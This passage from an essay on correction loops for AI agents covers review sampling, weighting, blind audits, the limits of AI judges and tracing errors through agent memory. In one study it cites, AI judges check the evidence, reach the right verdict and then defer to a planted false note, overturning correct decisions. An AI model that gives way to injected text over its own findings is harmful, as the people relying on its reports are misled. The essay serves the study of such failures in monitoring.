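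The shop could also discount errors that it found only because it looked harder. Ensign and colleagues propose dropping each discovered incident from the data with a probability equal to its district's share of patrols. In week 25 of the example, the shop would drop 91% of the 20 missing-parcel errors and 9% of the 1.8 damage errors. That leaves about 1.8 and 1.7, the correct ratio of 11 to 10, so the following week's reviews would split 105 to 95. The shop would drop the errors only from the count it uses to allocate reviews, and could still train on all the corrections.

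Ensign and colleagues tested this filter in a simulation of PredPol, a commercial program for directing patrols, using crime records and estimates of drug use from Oakland. Without the filter, the program's predictions varied wildly between runs and didn't settle at the right ratio between districts. With it, they fluctuated around that ratio. The filter uses only the program's inputs, so a police force could apply it without access to the software's internals.

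### Reviewing a random share

Throwing away errors is wasteful when the shop finds only about 20 a week. It could instead reserve some reviews for a random sample:

1. Before anyone looks at the decisions, a program selects each one with the same probability, say 5%.
2. The reviewer reads every selected decision, including those that look routine.
3. The shop estimates the agent's error rate from this sample alone.
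4. It spends the remaining 150 or so reviews wherever it expects to find errors.

The random sample finds fewer errors per hour than targeted reviews do, but it covers requests that nobody suspects. Suppose 20 requests a week involve a late delivery and the agent gets them all wrong. A 5% sample would include about one of them a week and would have a 98% chance of including at least one within four weeks, though the reviewer would still have to recognize the error.

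Such a sample is too small to detect minor differences in error rates. The shop would need about 15,000 random reviews of each type of request to reliably distinguish a 10% error rate from an 11% one. Until it had better evidence, it could treat the rates as equal instead of using small differences in the counts to choose which requests to review.

### Weighting by the chance of review

The targeted reviews can also contribute to the estimate if the shop knows how likely each decision was to get one. This method is called inverse-probability weighting:

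1. The shop gives every decision $i$ a chance of review $\pi_i$ above zero, and records it.
2. A random draw with that probability determines whether the reviewer reads the decision.
3. Each reviewed decision counts $1/\pi_i$ times, standing in for similar decisions that nobody read.
4. With $e_i = 1$ for an error and $e_i = 0$ otherwise, the estimated error rate over the reviewed decisions is

$$\hat q = \frac{\sum_i e_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}$$

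Suppose the agent marks 100 of its 1,000 decisions as doubtful. The reviewer reads all of these and a random ninth of the other 900, which again makes 200 reviews. He finds 46 errors among the doubtful decisions and 6 among the others. The unweighted error rate is 52 out of 200, or 26%. With weights, the 6 errors count nine times each:

$$\hat q = \frac{46 + 6 \times 9}{100 + 100 \times 9} = 10\%$$

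The shop can use the same weights in fine-tuning so that the training data represent all requests, not mainly the doubtful ones. In a preliminary test with simulated recommenders, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make users less alike and give them more of what they liked.

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, show how misleading unweighted estimates can be. They simulated a model with known performance, hid some of the labels and evaluated it on the rest:

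| Cases that keep their labels | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Mostly hard ones | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Mostly easy ones | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Positive cases twice as often as negative ones | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Negative cases twice as often as positive ones | 0.84 | 0.61 |

The model was the same in every row. Weighting by the known probabilities restored the correct values each time. Someone checking only AUC would have missed the problem in the last two rows.

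They then trained models on Stanford patient records to predict whether three common blood tests would give abnormal results. In the simulation, doctors get an alert not to order a test when the model predicts its result with high confidence. When doctors follow the alerts, the hospital never gets results for the easy cases, and the model appears to get worse because only hard ones remain. The measured AUC fell by up to 20%, enough that a hospital might abandon a useful model.

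Corbin and colleagues propose withholding a random share of the alerts. If the hospital withholds 5%, each test that goes ahead because its alert was withheld counts 20 times. In simulations, this method recovered the true AUC at every alert threshold they tried. The simulations used real patients and test results, with simulated alerts and doctors' responses.

### When the weights fail

Weighting can't correct for decisions that had no chance of review. If the shop never reads refunds under \$10, it has no reviewed cases to weight. A very small chance of review is almost as bad. If the reviewer reads one small refund in 200, each error he finds counts as 200, so the estimate depends heavily on whether he happens to find one. Corbin and colleagues likewise found that weighted estimates became less precise as they withheld fewer alerts.

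The weights also fail if the shop doesn't know each decision's true chance of review. A reviewer who picks decisions that look odd can't say how likely each one was to be picked. The shop could estimate the probabilities from its records, but the reviewer's choices may depend on something the records leave out. Corbin and colleagues raise this objection to estimating how often doctors follow alerts, since doctors may respond to signs that aren't in a patient's file. A computer-generated random draw avoids the problem because the shop sets the probability itself.

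Even correct weights adjust only for which decisions the reviewer reads, not for his mistakes. If a wrong refusal had a one-in-nine chance of review and he accepts it because he saw the agent's answer, the estimate counts it as nine correct refusals. If the shop also trains with the weights, that mistake has nine times the influence of a mistake on a doubtful decision.

### What a correction adds to a click

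A click shows that a user was interested in something the recommender offered, but not what they would have preferred instead. A correction can contain an answer the agent never proposed, and it can apply beyond the case reviewed. The note on the kettle case, for example, also applies to unreviewed late deliveries. A correction loop may therefore need far fewer reviews than a recommender needs clicks. An approval is more like a click, because it only shows that the reviewer was satisfied with the agent's answer.

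The shop can also go back to decisions it didn't review at the time. If it has kept the delivery dates and customers' messages, a reviewer can still work out which of last March's refusals were wrong. A film service, by contrast, can't find out whether a user would have watched a film it didn't show back then, and police can't go back and patrol streets they missed.

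## How can a locked-in error be detected and removed?

A reviewer could use the refund shop's records to work out which of last March's refusals were wrong, but would need a reason to look. A locked-in error gives no such reason, because the reviewer accepts it and the agent repeats it. The shop needs judgments from outside this loop to find the error. Removing it also requires finding everything that later decisions built on it.

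### Scores that check the loop against itself

The simplest score is the share of decisions the reviewer accepts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that this share is a biased estimate of accuracy unless the reviewer is perfect. The share follows the same formula as the average reward from a noisy verifier, so it rises when the reviewer accepts more of the wrong decisions.

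The refund reviewer accepts 97% of right decisions. Suppose that refusals counted from the order date gradually spread, and that he nearly always accepts them:

| True accuracy | Wrong decisions he accepts | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 89.5% |
| 85% | 60% | 91.2% |
| 80% | 80% | 93.3% |

The score rises by almost four points while accuracy falls by ten. Retraining tends to raise the numbers in the middle column because it removes the errors he catches and leaves the ones he misses.

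Holding back some of the stored decisions as a test set doesn't help detect the error, because the test labels contain the same mistake as the training labels. Such a test would show whether the agent had merely memorized its training data, but it would penalize an agent that counted correctly from the delivery date. Wrong labels can also lower a model's score on public benchmarks. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 32.4% of the labels were wrong in one half of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that models find difficult. With corrected labels, the best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%.

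### Judging the case again without the answer

A blind audit replaces the stored label with a fresh judgment:

1. A program draws decisions at random from everything the agent decided, including those the reviewer accepted, those he corrected and those nobody read.
2. It hides the agent's answer, the stored label and the reviewer's notes, along with any later message that gives the outcome away, such as a customer's complaint about a refusal.
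3. Someone who has never worked with the agent decides the case from the original records and the written policy.
4. The program compares this decision with the agent's answer and with the stored label, if there is one.
5. A third person settles the disagreements. They see both answers in random order and don't know which came from the audit.

This procedure differs from an ordinary random review in its second step, which matters even when a careful auditor checks the evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested whether checking the evidence protects a judge, using four AI judges that could investigate another agent's work with tools. A single false note, attributed to an authority, overturned up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In 67% to 75% of these harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge checked the evidence, reached the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note.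 People may behave differently, but the crowdworkers who saw GPT-4's labels also moved a long way towards them.

The fifth step is needed because auditors make mistakes too. Suppose the agent gets 5% of 811 cases wrong and the auditor misjudges 2% of the cases. The audit would find about 40 real errors and wrongly flag about 15 correct cases. Without a second look, the shop would overstate its error rate by more than a third.

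### How many cases does it take?

To estimate an error rate of about $p$ to within a margin $d$, with 95% confidence, the audit needs roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

cases. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of 1.5 percentage points, this is $3.84 \times 0.0475 / 0.000225 \approx 811$. Halving the margin quadruples the work:

| Margin around a 5% error rate | Cases to judge |
|---|---|
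| ±3 points | 203 |
| ±1.5 points | 811 |
| ±1 point | 1,825 |
| ±0.5 points | 7,299 |

At five minutes each, auditing 811 cases would take about 68 hours, or four weeks of the reviewer's current caseload, plus time to settle the disagreements. The shop could spread the audit over a year at 16 cases a week, but the agent would have changed by the time the audit was finished.

An overall rate is also an imprecise way to find a locked-in error. Late deliveries make up 20 of the shop's 1,000 weekly requests, so getting them all wrong would add only two points to the rate, which an audit with a margin of 1.5 points might barely detect. But about 16 of the 811 cases would be late deliveries, and anyone who read the disagreements would notice 16 errors with the same cause, so reading the disagreements is at least as important as counting them.

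Once the shop suspects that the error affects late deliveries, it can audit only those. If it checks 59 at random and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate for late deliveries is below 5%, because a rate of 5% or more would produce an error-free sample less than 5% of the time ($0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$). At 20 late deliveries a week, collecting the sample takes three weeks.

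### Mistakes that everyone makes

Hiding the agent's answer keeps it from influencing the auditor, but the auditor can still pick up errors from the company's own materials. If the staff manual wrongly counts the 30 days from the order date, the auditor will make the same mistake as the agent, and the audit will find no disagreement however large the sample is.

Zhang, who compared weak and strong software tests, suggests two ways to reduce the same limit. One is to use checkers likely to make different mistakes, such as people with different instructions and models from different companies. The other is to replace judgment with mechanical checks wherever possible. In the refund shop, a short program could compare the courier's delivery date with the date of the customer's message. It would find every miscounted refusal in the store, whatever the staff believed, if whoever wrote it had read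 the actual policy. Errors that look right to every available checker would still go unmeasured.

Experts can disagree widely on tasks that have no written policy. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Their preferences agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions, and 68% of the time afterwards among preferences held with strong confidence. The comparison was always between researchers from different discussions, so the increase doesn't simply mean that partners had persuaded each other. Some disagreements had come from misreading a proposal, which is a good reason for auditors to talk, but only after each has recorded a judgment. An audit of work like this can't measure an error rate much smaller than the experts' own rate of disagreement.

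### Can another model do the audit?

Having a model judge 811 refunds would cost very little. The usual way to make its verdicts trustworthy is to combine them with a few true labels. Let $s_j$ be 1 if blind auditors find output $j$ right and 0 if they find it wrong, and let $\tilde s_j$ be the model judge's verdict on the same output. With $n$ audited outputs and a much larger number $N$ that only the judge has seen, the estimated accuracy is

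$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(s_j - \tilde s_j\big)$$

The first part is the judge's average score, and the second corrects it by the judge's average error on the audited cases. This gives the right answer on average however biased the judge is. What the judge contributes is precision, and Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, work out how much. With the best possible weighting of the two parts, the judge multiplies the value of each true label by at most

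$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They then prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model gives right answers. Such a judge can therefore cut the number of true labels by half at most, from 811 to about 406, however many outputs it reads.

This is because when a judge like this rejects an output, the output is right at least half the time, and the shop needs true labels to find out exactly how often the rejections are wrong. High agreement with the truth doesn't by itself make a judge useful. If the agent is right 95% of the time, a judge that approves everything agrees with the truth 95% of the time but catches no errors.

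The limit applies to people too. The refund reviewer's verdicts are correct in 94.5% of cases, more than the agent's 90%, so the theorem doesn't cover him. But his $\rho^2$ is about 0.49, so adding his verdicts to a blind audit would still save only about half of the labels.

Dorner and colleagues also tested models that were strong at the time as judges of multiple-choice answers and chatbot replies. The possible saving in labels stayed below half in almost every case, and was often much smaller. The exceptions were mainly judges far better than the model they were judging. In general, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can save up to three quarters of the labels. A shop that runs a small, cheap agent might well be able to afford such a judge. One might also be available for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

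Without any true labels, a judge can rate an improved model as worse. Suppose the shop grades a new version of its agent by comparing its answers with the old version's. If the new version is right wherever the old one was and also corrects some of the old one's mistakes, each correction counts as an error. Dorner and colleagues prove that for questions with two possible answers, this method ranks such improved models in the reverse order of their accuracy.

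### How current models do as auditors

The theorem doesn't establish how accurate today's judges are, and evidence from 2026 suggests that their accuracy varies with the task. On the clearest 92 pairs of proposals in *TASTE*, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. The test is small, so the model's true figure could be about ten points higher or lower. Its figure was higher, at 69%, on pairs written for different research questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it.

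Models are also worst at finding the errors that matter most in a feedback loop. Zhang asked two large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, to distinguish correct programs from wrong ones that had passed weak tests. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.89 and 0.79 when a small model had written the wrong programs, but 0.62 and 0.64 when the wrong programs were their own. They did about as badly on each other's errors, so strong models' errors may be harder to detect in general. The evidence is limited to two judges and one set of problems, but it suggests that using another company's model as the judge would not necessarily solve the problem.

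*Hard or Mislabeled?* compared two model judges with a person who labeled pictures blind. Across most of the sources checked this way, the judges jointly found about two thirds of the wrong labels that the person found. In one source, ImageNet-A, they found almost none. Correcting for the judges' known error rates didn't fix this, because the rates differed between sets of pictures. The estimated share of wrong labels in the whole benchmark ranged from 37% to 58%, depending on which set the error rates came from, while the estimate from the person's labels was 36%. A shop would have the same problem if it measured its judge's error rate on ordinary refunds and applied that rate to late deliveries.

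*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that without a reference answer, a judge's ability to evaluate answers is limited by its ability to find them. A judge given the right answer only has to compare, which is much easier, but someone must first do the auditor's work of finding that answer. Researchers are also short of reference answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored only 15 of 54 code directories and a model calibrated on their scores labeled the other 39, so the reported agreement is mostly with another model.

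### When a lenient judge keeps bad memories alive

Some agents store reusable skills and retire those that keep failing, which is supposed to remove errors without an audit. *The Blind Curator* (2026) studies what happens when a lenient model judges what counts as a failure. Agents still retired failing skills when the judge made random mistakes in both directions. But when it counted failures as successes often enough, they stopped retiring skills, and no amount of further data made them start again.

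A simplified version shows why there is a threshold. Suppose the agent retires any skill with a recorded failure rate above 40%, and one skill fails 60% of the time. If the judge passes a share $m$ of failures, the recorded rate settles at $0.6(1-m)$. This is below 40% for any $m$ above one third, so the agent keeps the skill, and running more trials doesn't correct the error. If the judge instead got a random 20% of all verdicts wrong, the recorded rate would be 56%, and the agent would still retire the skill.

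Overall quality often held steady in these experiments after retirement had stopped. It fell only where the false passes also prevented the agent from creating new skills, so aggregate scores could not reliably detect the failure. *The Blind Curator* recommends planting known defects before deployment and counting how many the judge passes. The refund shop could do this with little effort, using 50 refusals that count from the order date. The test also works for human reviewers, but it covers only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of.

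Judges also differ widely in how well they keep false beliefs out of memory. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) had models decide which statements to admit to a memory shared by several agents. It measured damage as the number of times agents read from the memory while a false belief was available in it. A Qwen judge admitted all 78 candidate statements, and the damage was 147, the same as with no judge. A Llama judge, working with a different group of agents, reduced the damage from 145 to 72.

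The agent's own ratings of its memory are no more reliable. In ACE, an agent writes itself a playbook of lessons and tags the ones that help. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) measured the actual effect of 81 blocks of such lessons through randomized experiments. The correlation between tags and effects was only 0.21, and the most harmful blocks had more "helpful" tags than any others except the most helpful blocks. The full playbook scored 51.2. Pruning it by any kind of judgment did not raise the score, but pruning by measured effect raised it to 61.9. The refund shop could test its entries the same way, by leaving each one out of a random share of prompts. It would have to score the results against blind labels, though, because the reviewer's verdicts would favor the lamp refusal.

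### Tracing an error through memory

Suppose an audit has found the lamp refusal. To find the decisions and rules it influenced, the shop needs a record of each entry's source and how it was used. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) considers such records underdeveloped in current memory systems. It recommends storing each item's source, when it was written, its later changes, when the system retrieved it, what used it, whether it conflicts with other items, and whether anyone has invalidated it.

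*MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use such records to find the origin of a wrong answer. Tracing code added to a memory system makes every run produce a graph, whose nodes are pieces of information, such as messages or summaries, and the operations that turned one into another. An AI agent then searches the graph for the earliest faulty operation whose correction would have led to the right answer, assuming that every later step worked properly. It starts with the original messages most relevant to the question and its correct answer, and follows their information forward until it reaches a step that damaged that information.

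The researchers tested this on 160 real failures from four memory systems, for which people had identified the faulty step by hand. With GPT-5.4 doing the tracing, the results were:

| Method | Named the right type of error | Found the faulty step | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the whole log at once | 51.9% | 18.8% | 0.9 |
| Follow the graph | 54.4% | 38.1% | 4.1 |
| Search a log of separate steps | 53.8% | 46.3% | 1.0 |

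Even the best method missed the faulty step more than half the time overall. It found the step 87.5% of the time in a plain retrieval store, the design most like the refund shop's, but only 35% of the time in EverMemOS, a more elaborate system. Deng and colleagues also used the diagnoses to rewrite the memory systems' prompts automatically, which raised performance by up to 7.62 percentage points.

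MemTrace needs the correct answer before it can start, so it can't replace the audit. It also assumes a single faulty step per failure and looks for where an error began, whereas a shop that has found the lamp entry needs to know where it went. The same kind of graph can answer that if the shop follows it in the other direction:

1. Mark the lamp entry as invalid, so that the agent stops retrieving it.
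2. List every decision that had the entry in its prompt, and every stored entry or rule that came from those decisions.
3. Repeat the search from each of these until it finds nothing new.
4. Judge the listed decisions again from the original records. Keep the right ones and correct the others.
5. Delete each affected rule and write a new one from the corrected records.

This list will include many entries that the error did not affect, because the agent often ignores what it retrieves. Judging them again takes some time, but leaving one bad copy in place could restart the chain. Rebuilding a rule is safer than rewording it, since the old wording may preserve part of the mistake. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) describes a system that discards a skill when the policy behind it changes substantially, then builds another from fresh evidence. If the system finds no evidence, it creates no skill.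 The repair experiments with planted errors also suggest restarting any open conversation in which the error has appeared.

### Returning to earlier weights

If the shop has fine-tuned its agent on the lamp refusal, the cleanest remedy is to restore the last version before that training run, correct the data and train again. This requires keeping the old weights and the data from every later round.

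The later data need correcting too, because the affected agent helped to produce them. Suppose the error entered ten weeks ago and the shop has since stored 2,000 reviewed decisions, about 40 of which concern late deliveries. Since the audit has identified the pattern, someone can judge those 40 again and keep the other 1,960. Without knowing the pattern, the shop would have to either discard ten weeks of corrections or train on the same mistake again.

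Restoring an earlier version of the model may not be enough if the error existed before any fine-tuning, as it did with many of the wrong programs in Zhang's experiments. If the original model tended to count from the order date, the restored version will too, and the shop will have to add correct examples as well as remove wrong ones.

### Unlearning and editing

Retraining is expensive for large models, so researchers have looked for ways to change the existing weights directly. Machine unlearning aims for a model that behaves as if it had never trained on certain examples. A common approach is to make those examples less probable while preserving performance on others, by minimizing

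$$L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) - \lambda\, L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

where each $L$ is the model's loss on one set of examples and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If $\lambda$ is too low, the model still follows the bad examples, and if it is too high, the model loses abilities that it shares with them.

Unlearning often hides material without removing it. Researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten content by rephrasing the question, training the model a little further, or storing its weights at lower numerical precision. Further training is a particular concern in a correction loop, which routinely trains the model on new corrections. Unlearning is also poorly suited to fixing a wrong decision. Making "refuse" less likely for the lamp doesn't teach the agent how to count the days, and copies of the mistake that nobody has listed will continue to reinforce it.

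Model editing tries to replace one association with another. In a simple version, a layer of the network is a matrix $W$ that turns an input vector $k$ into an output $Wk$. To make the output $v$ instead, with the smallest possible change to the matrix, the editor sets

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{\lVert k\rVert^2}$$

For any other input $k'$, the output then changes by

$$(v - Wk)\,\frac{k\cdot k'}{\lVert k\rVert^2}$$

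An edit therefore changes the output for an unrelated input if that input's vector overlaps with the edited one, and it nearly always does, at least slightly. These changes add up. If each edit shifts some unrelated output by 1% of its size in a random direction, 100 edits shift it by about 10%, and 10,000 edits by about as much as the output itself. Edits that push in similar directions do damage much sooner. In experiments with long series of edits, models have gradually lost earlier edits and then, in some cases, abruptly lost much of their general ability. More careful methods protect selected inputs and delay this, but a shop with 21 corrections a week would make over 1,000 edits a year. Editing also works best for single facts, such as who runs a company, whereas the refund error is a procedure that applies to thousands of different requests.

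Whichever method the shop chooses, it has to test the result on late deliveries not used in the repair, judged blind. On the old test set, the repaired agent would lose points for every refusal it no longer makes. The shop should also repeat the test after the next round of fine-tuning, because any copies it missed could have affected the weights again.
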